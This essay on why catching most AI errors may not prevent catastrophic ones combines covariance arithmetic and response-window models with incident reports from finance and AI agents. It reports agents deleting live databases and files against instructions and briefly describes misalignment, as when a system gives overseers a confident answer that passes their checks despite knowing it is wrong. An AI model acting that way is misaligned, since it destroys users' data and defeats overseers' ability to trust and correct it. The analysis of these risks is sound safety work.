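# Why catching most AI errors may not prevent the catastrophic ones

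## AI mistakes and the case that they correct themselves

An AI mistake is a harmful action or output that neither the user, the developer nor the AI system intended to be harmful. Until recently, most such mistakes were errors in text. For example, one AI system mistook a joke for advice and recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, which a reader could ignore. AI agents are programs, built on language models, that run commands, edit files and spend money on a user's behalf, so their mistakes can do damage before anyone reviews them. Even so, people catch and repair many of these errors, often with little effort. Researchers dispute whether that record is evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. The answer depends on what correction involves and which errors get corrected.

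### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

Safety researchers often sort AI harms by who, if anyone, intended them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does this in setting out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Misuse is harm that the user intends, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is harm that the AI system causes knowingly and against its developer's wishes. For example, it might give its overseers a confident answer that passes their checks, despite having information that the answer is wrong. A mistake is harm that nobody intends. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance,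 so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut.

Whether an error counts as misalignment or a mistake depends largely on whether the system made it "knowingly". Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing something if the information is present in the model or its training, whether or not the system could put it into words. A lending model that turns down minority applicants because of a learned bias is therefore misaligned, even though nobody wanted the bias. An assistant that jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody had told it about the funeral.

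A definition based only on intention is broader and also covers the biased lender. The difference matters for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses, includes a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. DeepMind's researchers might well classify the case as misalignment because the agent had those instructions, but under the broader definition it is a mistake if nobody wanted the deletion. Reassurance about mistakes in DeepMind's narrow sense does not automatically extend to such cases.

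Mistakes in the narrow sense come from a lack of ability or information, and Shah and colleagues expect them to do more harm as agents act more on the world. For example, medical staff share much of what matters by word of mouth, so an agent that sees only the digital records can reason well and still choose badly. An agent that splits a problem into nested pieces can also lose track of the overall goals and limits while working on one piece. Fortune (2026) reported a simple case involving the engineer Alexey Grigorev. A small setup error on a new laptop misled Anthropic's Claude Code about what was real and what was safe to delete, and while clearing up duplicates it erased the network, services and database behind a live website. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support.

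### How people correct a mistake, and where correction fails

Correcting an error means stopping or reversing it before its harm becomes permanent. This takes up to four steps: noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do about it, stopping the action, and reversing its effects.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 documented incidents and found breakdowns all along this path. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that blocked and admitted the wrong people, and nobody noticed before it went out in more than 170 apps. A user of the open-source agent OpenClaw noticed it mass-deleting a Gmail inbox, but repeated stop commands had no effect. While clearing one project's cache, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped an entire drive partition with a command that skips the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the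 data largely failed.

People can also make the wrong decision, sometimes before the error has begun. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI coding tool who clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, then watched the agent run a deletion command on the user's home folders. The tool had asked for permission, as its designers intended, but the user had given it too early and too broadly.

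An undo function doesn't guarantee that the work can be recovered either. Hapuarachchi collected 128 public reports of people using recovery tools such as undo, checkpoints and activity logs on real work. They recovered the work fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Most of the reports rest on complaints that users filed on the software site GitHub after something broke, so the counts don't show how often recovery fails in general.

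AI agents can notice an error and fail to recover from it, or recover from an error they never noticed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents worked through long tasks in software, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the step at which each run first went wrong. After that first mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent they never detected the error. Software agents often missed their mistakes but recovered, because feedback from the programs they were working on caught what their reasoning had not. Agents operating a computer more often detected the error but stayed stuck. No person was available to help in these tests, so the figures indicate how much correction has to come from someone or something else.

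The number of chances people have to correct an agent depends on how they set it up. Wang and colleagues found that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. With the same model and the same task, a user can have many chances to step in or none. A correction rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

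Undoing one error is also different from learning enough to prevent the next. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The hosting company, Railway, has since undone the deletion by recovering the database, and the customer has all its data back, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

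Railway then changed its system so that every deletion waits 48 hours. Customers who deleted data through its dashboard already had that long to change their minds, but a deletion command sent directly by a program, as the agent's was, had taken effect at once. Undoing an error has to happen before the damage is final, but this second kind of correction, learning from the error, can begin afterwards and still prevent a repeat. Collections such as *The Agent Incident Registry* exist for that purpose. But learning helps only those who come later, and it requires somebody to survive the first case and understand it.

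### What counts as a catastrophe

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus when given the job of renumbering pages. Dropbox still had the files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

A deleted folder can be lost permanently without being a catastrophe, because the damage is limited. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an AI agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition. The backup system had failed too, so the makers had to cut the whole season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than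 AI. Whatever the cause, months of work were permanently lost, but the loss affected only one television production.

In the argument about AI mistakes, a catastrophe is what Shah and colleagues at DeepMind call "severe harm", meaning an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold for society to settle, but they place harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, below it and the permanent destruction of humanity far above it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. This section follows DeepMind in leaving the threshold open. A reactor accident or the loss of an airliner is a disaster and a useful comparison, but it may fall well short of severe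 harm.

At this scale, learning from mistakes loses much of its value. Most technologies become safer through what Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate", in which companies release a product in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. Shah and colleagues consider this insufficient for severe harm, because the first harm observed could be the catastrophe itself. Grey and Segerie point out that after an existential catastrophe, humanity could not learn from the mistake at all.

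### Why DeepMind expects severe mistakes to be rare

Shah and colleagues think that severe harm is much more likely to come from misuse or misalignment than from mistakes. A hacker searches for gaps in a defense, and a misaligned AI system might do the same, but mistakes happen without anyone trying to get past the defense. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should therefore work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. People who face adversaries build defenses against deliberate attack, which should also hold against accidents, and places where accidents are the main worry, such as industrial plants, already have precautions. They also expect more capable AI systems to make fewer mistakes.

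Shah and colleagues recommend further measures for situations that need more assurance. Governments and companies can keep AI out of settings where a few wrong actions could be ruinous, and the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Engineers can add a "shield", a separate check that allows an action only after verifying that it is safe, as they did for an AI system that cooled data centers. Developers can widen deployment gradually, as the makers of self-driving cars do, and fix faults while the stakes are still low.

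They worry more about AI used in original research and in the military. An AI system doing research might develop a harmful technology without recognizing the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have already warned about its risks. Armed forces might also deploy AI where the stakes are extreme because they fear falling behind a rival.

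The paper sets mistakes aside because it ranks them below misuse and misalignment, though it does not put their risk at zero. This conclusion depends on people continuing to apply safety engineering to AI systems. The paper also notes that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because severe harm is "a very high bar". This caveat weakens the evidence more than its brevity suggests. If hardly any event of any origin causes harm that severe, few human mistakes would have done so even under mediocre precautions, so safety engineering cannot fully explain why such harm has been rare.

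Experience with agents also gives the optimists some support. Baude, Grigorev and PocketOS all got their data back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 60 percent were recoverable, even though the collection probably leans towards bad cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also optimistic, because they think society tends to guard high-stakes uses more closely.

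The insurance study also finds that the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 it was a lawsuit against Google alleging that false statements in its AI search feature had cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that if nobody works to control extreme risks, losses could become heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events would make up much of the total. An AI model's ordinary performance may give little warning of such events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, nobody can forecast the rare results by observing only the common inputs.

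The selection argument builds on that difficulty. People correct most AI errors because most are slow enough to catch, plain enough to see and possible to reverse. Errors that are fast, hidden or irreversible are the most likely to escape correction, and so the most likely to become disasters. The share of all errors that people correct mostly reflects the easy cases, so a high share may be weak evidence about the rare, extreme errors, where most of the possible harm may lie.

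## The selection argument as a calculation

The selection argument is a claim about averages that we can state in a few lines of arithmetic. Writing it out shows which parts follow from logic alone and which depend on facts about AI systems and their overseers. It also shows how two people can agree on the average correction rate (the share of all errors that people correct) and still expect very different numbers of disasters.

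### From one error to many

Let c be the chance that someone corrects a given AI mistake in time, and k the chance that the mistake causes a disaster if nobody does. A disaster happens only if the mistake goes uncorrected and then turns out badly, so its chance is (1 − c) × k. For example, if c is 0.9 and k is 0.01, the chance of a disaster is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

If there are N mistakes, each with its own c and k, the expected number of disasters is the sum of their individual chances of causing one, which equals N times the mean of (1 − c) × k. This is the average number of disasters over many imagined repetitions of the same N mistakes.

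Someone who knew only the averages would probably calculate N × (1 − mean c) × (mean k) instead. This shortcut multiplies the number of errors that escape by the danger of an average error. It can go wrong because the mean of a product is not generally the product of the means. The gap between the two is the covariance of c and k:

Cov(c, k) = mean of (c × k) − (mean c) × (mean k)

Since (1 − c) × k equals k − (c × k), its mean is the mean of k minus the mean of (c × k). Substituting the definition of covariance for that last term gives the full formula:

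Expected disasters = N × [(1 − mean c) × (mean k) − Cov(c, k)]

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Here, it is calculated by multiplying each error's difference from the average c by its difference from the average k, then averaging the products over all the errors. If people correct dangerous errors less often than ordinary ones, a high k tends to go with a low c and the covariance is negative. Because the formula subtracts the covariance, there are then more disasters than the shortcut predicts. If people correct dangerous errors more often, the covariance is positive and the shortcut predicts too many disasters. If they correct both equally often, the covariance is zero and the shortcut is exactly right.

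The dispute over the selection argument is largely about the sign and size of the covariance. The argument requires it to be negative and large compared with the rest of the formula. A skeptic can reply that it is positive, or negative but too small to matter. A skeptic can also say that k is tiny for every kind of error, in which case the covariance hardly matters.

The formula needs few assumptions. The errors need not be independent, because expected values add even when one error makes another more likely. "Disaster" can mean anything from a plane crash to DeepMind's "severe harm", as long as the meaning stays fixed, and a higher threshold lowers every k. The formula does treat correction as all or nothing, so a partly repaired error counts as an escaped error with a lower k.

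### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and these make the effect easy to see.

Suppose that AI systems make 1,000,000 errors. Of these, 990,000 are ordinary. People correct 99.5% of them, and each uncorrected one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The other 10,000 errors are fast, hidden or irreversible. People correct only half of these, and each uncorrected one has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster.

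The average correction rate is 99.0%, and about 9,950 of the million errors escape. The mean k across all the errors is about 1 in 9,100, so the shortcut predicts about 1.1 disasters. Counted separately, the 4,950 ordinary errors that escape cause about 0.05 disasters, and the 5,000 dangerous ones cause 50. The true figure is therefore about 50, some 46 times the prediction.

The shortcut fails because dangerous errors are more common among the errors that escape than among errors overall. They are 1% of all errors but half of those that escape, because people catch nearly all the ordinary ones. The average k among escaped errors is about 1 in 200. Multiplying the number of escaped errors by this average, instead of the average for all errors, gives the right answer without a covariance term.

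Risk analysts have long used this second calculation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that it credits to Kaplan and Garrick (1981). The paper scores an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that the agent violates a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, by the expected severity of a violation. Because it averages severity over violations only, harmless behavior elsewhere cannot lower that average.

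They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they think averaging it with other qualities would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, similarly note that a few lapses can matter greatly when judging whether a system is safe.

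Even a severity-weighted score can understate the most serious errors if its range of weights is too narrow. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so an agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. In the invented example, an uncaught dangerous error is 1,000 times as likely to end in disaster as an uncaught ordinary one, but these weights differ only by a factor of four.

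The average can also badly mislead people who are choosing what to improve. Suppose one company raises the correction of ordinary errors from 99.5% to 99.9%. Its average rises to 99.40%, and about 50 disasters remain. Another company leaves ordinary errors alone and raises the correction of dangerous ones from 50% to 90%. Its average rises to 99.41%, and about 10 disasters remain. A customer or regulator who saw only the averages could not tell the two companies apart. Counting escaped errors would not help much either, since 5,990 escape in the first case and 5,950 in the second.

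| Correction rate, ordinary errors | Correction rate, dangerous errors | Average correction rate | Disasters predicted from the averages | True expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 50% | 99.0% | 1.1 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 99.40% | 0.66 | 50 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 99.41% | 0.65 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 99.99% | 99.50% | 0.54 | 0.06 |

With these inputs, each percentage point of extra correction among the dangerous errors prevents one disaster, while correcting every ordinary error would prevent only a twentieth of one. But a one-point improvement among ordinary errors raises the average 99 times as much as the same improvement among dangerous errors, because there are 99 times as many of them. Rewarding staff for raising the average would therefore push them towards correcting ordinary errors, the work that prevents the fewest disasters.

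### The same formula with a skeptic's numbers

The last row of the table shows the skeptic's case, in which people guard against the dangerous errors so well that they correct 99.99% of them. Only one of the 10,000 then goes uncorrected, and it adds 0.01 expected disasters to the 0.05 from ordinary errors. The true figure is about 0.06, while the shortcut gives 0.54. The covariance is now positive, and anyone relying on the averages would overestimate the risk by a factor of nine. The priorities also change, since ordinary errors now account for about five-sixths of the remaining risk.

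The covariance changes sign when people correct dangerous errors as often as ordinary ones, which in this example is 99.5% of the time. But a negative covariance isn't enough to make the selection argument important. If people corrected 99.4% of the dangerous errors, the covariance would be negative, but the true number of disasters would be 0.65, against a prediction of 0.55. There would be 50 disasters only if people corrected dangerous errors much less often than ordinary ones.

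The covariance could plausibly be negative or positive. Irreversible errors are hard to correct and more likely to do great harm, which pushes it down. People also take more care when more is at stake, which pushes it up. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect society to guard high-stakes uses more closely, are relying on the second effect. They also co-wrote the paper that keeps safety out of the overall average, so their optimism does not come from trusting averages.

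Some industries aim for extreme reliability where failure would be worst. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A regulator that sets a separate target for the worst outcome does not have to infer how often that outcome occurs from the average error rate. However, the aviation target is not evidence that the people overseeing AI agents come close to that level of reliability.

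For a catastrophe that humanity might not survive, the chance of at least one matters more than the expected number. If disasters strike independently, an expected 0.06 disasters means roughly a 6% chance of at least one, 1.1 means about a 67% chance, and 50 makes at least one almost certain. But AI errors may not be independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could cause many failures together. An expected 50 disasters could then mean a 5% chance of 1,000 at once and a 95% chance of none.

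### Where disasters come from and how many there are

Part of the selection argument is true by definition. A mistake has to be corrected before its harm is permanent, so every disaster that begins with a mistake begins with one that nobody corrected in time. Safety scientists have long started from this point. The psychologist James Reason (2000), who studied human error in hazardous industries, argued that what matters after an accident is how and why the defenses failed, not who blundered. Investigators will find failed defenses behind every such disaster, whether those defenses normally stop half of all errors or all but one in a billion.

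The further claim, that disasters come disproportionately from the kinds of error that people seldom correct, is nearly true by definition. If two kinds of error are equally dangerous when they go uncorrected, and people correct 99.5% of the first kind and 50% of the second, the second kind causes 100 times as many disasters per error.

The exception is an error that people leave alone because it doesn't matter, such as a clumsy sentence in a chatbot's reply. Adding 100,000 of these to the original million errors would lower the average correction rate from 99% to 90%, but there would still be about 50 disasters, so a low average can be as misleading as a high one.

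The selection argument is about where disasters come from, and it doesn't determine how many there will be. In the original example, the dangerous errors cause 99.9% of the expected disasters. Dividing every k by 1,000 leaves that share unchanged but reduces the expected total from 50 to 0.05, so there would probably never be a disaster.

The closest earlier statement of the argument in writing about AI risk is John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). It has the same limit, because it is about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) and not honest mistakes. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. Wentworth argues that if this loop works for alignment, humanity will probably survive, so the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly those in which the loop fails. His reasoning has the same form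 but applies to whole possible futures instead of single errors.

Wentworth uses this reasoning to decide where researchers should work, which requires knowing where the deaths would come from but not how likely those futures are. The loop can also work partly, just as c can take any value between 0 and 1. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether people could start with a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully iterate towards one that fully accepts correction. The reply still says that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

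Wentworth's essay also considers an objection that applies to honest mistakes: organizations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it has survived only because wiping out the human species is hard with twentieth-century capabilities. In the formula, this means k has been low, and the record does not show that c was high. If more capable technology raises k, the past record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But if Wentworth is right, the danger depends heavily on k, and the selection argument gives no estimate of k.

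Estimating the covariance would require both numbers for many individual errors. Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues (1981), in *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*, designed a scheme for collecting similar data at nuclear power plants. It has separate entries for an event's consequences, how someone detected it and its "potential for self-correction". Analysts can also use the detection entry to estimate how long the error went unnoticed. With records like these, an analyst could check whether the errors that were hardest to correct were also the most harmful, which a single average would not show.

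Rasmussen and colleagues also wanted a "denominator", the number of opportunities people had to make each kind of error. Even a long list of incidents doesn't include this number. They warned that a count of tasks can often be used as the denominator only for work very similar to that of the plant that supplied the data. Anyone who measured a coding agent's error rate on test projects and applied it to live databases would have the same problem.

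Even a complete record would not show k directly, because k is the chance of disaster if nobody steps in, and somebody did step in to correct the corrected errors. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Minor errors are also an uncertain guide to severe ones. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a forecast based on minor errors predicted too few severe errors for 17 of 21 language models.

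### The ceiling that the average sets

A high average correction rate still limits the expected number of disasters. Disasters cannot outnumber escaped errors, so their expected number cannot exceed N × (1 − mean c), whatever the covariance. In the original example this ceiling is 9,950, about 200 times the true figure of 50, but calculating it doesn't require knowing how dangerous any of the errors are.

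The ceiling is most useful when there are few errors. If a clinic's scheduling agent makes 200 errors a year and the staff correct 99.5% of them, only one escapes, so there can be at most one disaster a year. This holds only if the staff know about all the errors, because unnoticed errors are missing from the count and make the correction rate look better than it is.

A limit on k makes the ceiling much tighter. If engineers can show that no escaped error has more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, the ceiling in the original example falls from 9,950 to about 100, only twice the true figure. This requires knowing what the agent can reach and damage, which may be easier to establish than how often it will err. Following DeepMind's advice to keep AI out of settings where a few wrong actions could be ruinous limits the damage in this way, even if people get no better at catching errors.

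Without such a limit, the ceiling is of little use against catastrophes, because even one would be too many. People would have to correct 99.9999% of a million errors to lower the ceiling to a single disaster, and 99.9999999%, or all but one error in a billion, to lower it to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one disaster.

The ceiling weakens further as the number of errors grows. If N doubles, the ceiling doubles unless the share of errors that escape halves. To keep the ceiling where it was, an average correction rate of 99% would have to rise to 99.5% after one doubling and to 99.75% after the next.

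Something like this may already be happening. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that from 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents roughly quadrupled and usage grew about 20-fold, so the rate of incidents per use fell by about 80%. Despite this improvement, the expected number of disasters would have quadrupled if the mix of minor and serious incidents had stayed the same.

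The insurance study treats these figures cautiously because the data are noisy and cover only a few years, and the indices combine many different things, including deliberate misuse. Changes in how often people report incidents could also account for some of the growth. Even so, the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, provided usage grows faster than the rate declines.

Spreadsheets are an older example of how a low error rate can still make errors likely when there are many chances to make one. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reviews earlier studies that found errors in an average of 3.9% of cells, but in 94% of the spreadsheets inspected. If each cell independently has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 100 cells has about a 98% chance of containing at least one error. A wrong cell is rarely a disaster, so these studies show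 only the effect of N. The same calculation applies to an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a single task.

Growth in N matters even if the skeptic is right about the covariance. At the skeptic's invented rates, a million errors cause 0.06 expected disasters, but 100 million cause about 6. To keep the total at 0.06, people would have to make each error 100 times less likely to end in disaster, by correcting more errors or by limiting the harm uncorrected errors can do.

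## Errors that finish before anyone can respond

The response window for an error is the time between its start and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. If people take longer than this to notice the error, decide what to do and act, they will be too late to prevent the harm, however competent they are.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let W be the length of the window and m the average time people take to respond. Assume that someone who has not yet responded is always equally likely to do so in the next second. Response times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, in which the chance that nobody has responded by time W is exp(−W/m). The chance of correction, the c of the earlier formula, is therefore:

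c = 1 − exp(−W/m)

If the average response time m is 60 seconds, people correct about 15% of errors with a ten-second window and nearly all of those with a one-hour window. The table compares this with a user who checks on an agent only occasionally and takes 20 minutes on average to respond.

| Response window | Chance of correction, m = 60 seconds | Chance of correction, m = 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
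| 10 seconds | 15% | 0.8% |
| 1 minute | 63% | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 22% |
| 1 hour | nearly 100% | 95% |

The same team, using the same procedures, can therefore have very different correction rates for slow and fast errors. Suppose the one-minute team faces a million errors, of which 990,000 have a one-hour window and 10,000 have a ten-second window. It corrects 99.15% of them overall, but about 8,500 go uncorrected, and essentially all of those are fast errors.

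Training people to respond faster helps little when the window is very short. To catch 99% of ten-second errors, the team would need an average response time of about two seconds. Lengthening the window is easier. If every action waited a little under five minutes before taking effect, the team would catch 99% of the errors at its current speed. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works this way.

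The model probably overestimates how often people correct errors in the shortest windows, because it allows some instant responses. Anyone who needs at least 15 seconds to read a message and find the stop button will never correct an error that finishes in ten. The model also overestimates correction in long windows if nobody would notice the error at all.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty trading software. The software was conventional, not AI, but it acted on its own and faster than people could. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, gives a detailed timeline.

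The fault was several days old by then. From July 27, Knight had been installing new code on its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned that function on. The function had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when a customer's order was filled. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the function would keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on again.

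At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began to send staff emails that named the router and described an error. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, and Knight could have fixed the fault in that time without losing any money. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others.

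Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts at the opening, but that account held positions from several sources, so they could not easily tell where the large ones came from. The monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

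The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. The SEC warned that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### The flash crash and a five-second pause

In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. It began with a fund manager's program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. as the price fell rapidly.

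CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, disputes that this seller drove the fall. It points out that the manager made less than 5% of the sales in the last three and a half minutes of the decline, when prices fell most steeply. It also describes the sales as a legitimate hedge, designed to make up 9% of the market's trading volume. The program's behavior may therefore not have been an error in the way Knight's was. But nobody intended the crash, and it shows how automated trading can move faster than the people responsible for a market can respond.

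By 2:45:28 p.m., outstanding offers to buy E-mini futures had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software exists to prevent chain reactions (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each batch of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During a pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through.

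The E-mini hit its low for the day as the pause began. Prices then stabilized and later rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund manager's program continued selling until 2:51, so it sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts while prices were rising. The recovery therefore did not depend on stopping that seller. More likely, the pause gave buyers a chance to return.

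The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although one event cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without it, and CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard. In the model, people who take one minute on average to respond would do so within five seconds only 8% of the time, so much of the response probably came from other trading programs. The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares went through a separate crisis from about 2:45 to about 3:00.

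### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that in September 2026 the AI agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer made the claim in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security news site, gives the fullest account, summarizing the developer's own analysis. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or duplicate, of the project. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location on the disk. The script followed them into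 the live project and deleted files there.

Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, an average of about 540 a second. Only 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The script also damaged the local record of earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent reported the problem in a message that began "Craig, stop and read", but the script had already finished.

A deletion like this does its damage file by file, so even a late response can save something. If the damage builds up evenly over D seconds, the average share that people save is:

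1 − (m/D) × [1 − exp(−D/m)]

When D is 103 seconds, a person who takes a minute on average to respond would save about half the files, and one who takes 20 minutes on average would save about 4%. The second figure is more realistic for an unattended agent, because people usually delegate a task so that they can do something else.

### How often speed defeats correction

The taxonomy by Wang and colleagues has a category called "no timely intervention" for incidents in which the failure is visible but nobody has a meaningful chance to stop the action before it takes effect. It includes 60 of their 695 incidents, about 9%. In 54 of the 60, the agent had high autonomy, meaning that it made and carried out decisions while the user only delegated, approved or observed. The other six involved low autonomy, where the user takes part at every step. In one of these, Apple's AI summarized news alerts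 about a darts semi-final and told users that a player had won the championship before the final took place.

Wang and colleagues include more than one subtype in these 60 incidents. In one, agents finish consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react, as in the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. In another, the agent never pauses for approval. Wang and colleagues don't count these subtypes separately, so the number of incidents in which speed was decisive is unknown.

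High-autonomy cases make up 90% of this category but only 35% of the whole collection (242 of 695). The response-window model would predict this difference, because users who take part in every step have more chances to respond. However, the researchers draw no conclusions from differences in their counts, because the collection contains only publicly reported incidents. It shows that some errors in real use happen too fast to correct, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

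The researchers also found 152 incidents in which nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed. The number of incidents in which nobody could repair the damage was also 42. These counts overlap because one incident can belong to several categories.

### Limits that work at machine speed

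A skeptic can accept that people are too slow but reply that correction need not depend on them, because limits, pauses and permission checks also run at machine speed. In the model, an automatic check with an average response time of a tenth of a second would stop almost every error that takes ten seconds, provided it recognized the error. A permission check can also prevent a dangerous action from starting.

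Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about such controls. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that the flash crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a sharp price move. They also hold that few real tasks need superhuman speed. If so, slowing down most AI systems would make them only slightly less useful.

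The file deletion supports this point, since clearing out an old copy of a project is not urgent. But a task that doesn't need superhuman speed can still go wrong at that speed. The script deleted hundreds of files a second because computers delete files that fast unless somebody slows them down.

The futures exchange had its pause ready before the flash crash, but the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares only in June 2010, the month after. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that these stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes. Regulators could add this rule afterwards because markets survived the crash, but a limit on errors that cause severe harm has to be in place before the first one happens.

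An automatic limit also catches only the errors that its designers built it to detect. Let p be the share of ten-second errors that trip the limit, and suppose the one-minute team handles the rest. The overall chance of correction is then about p + (1 − p) × 15%, which is about 92% if p is 90% and about 58% if p is 50%. Making the check faster would barely change these figures, which depend almost entirely on p.

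To raise p, somebody has to decide in advance what the software should measure, what value is too high and what happens automatically at that value. Knight had chosen a value, $2 million, but no automatic action. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, a check that should have caught 212 orders turning into millions.

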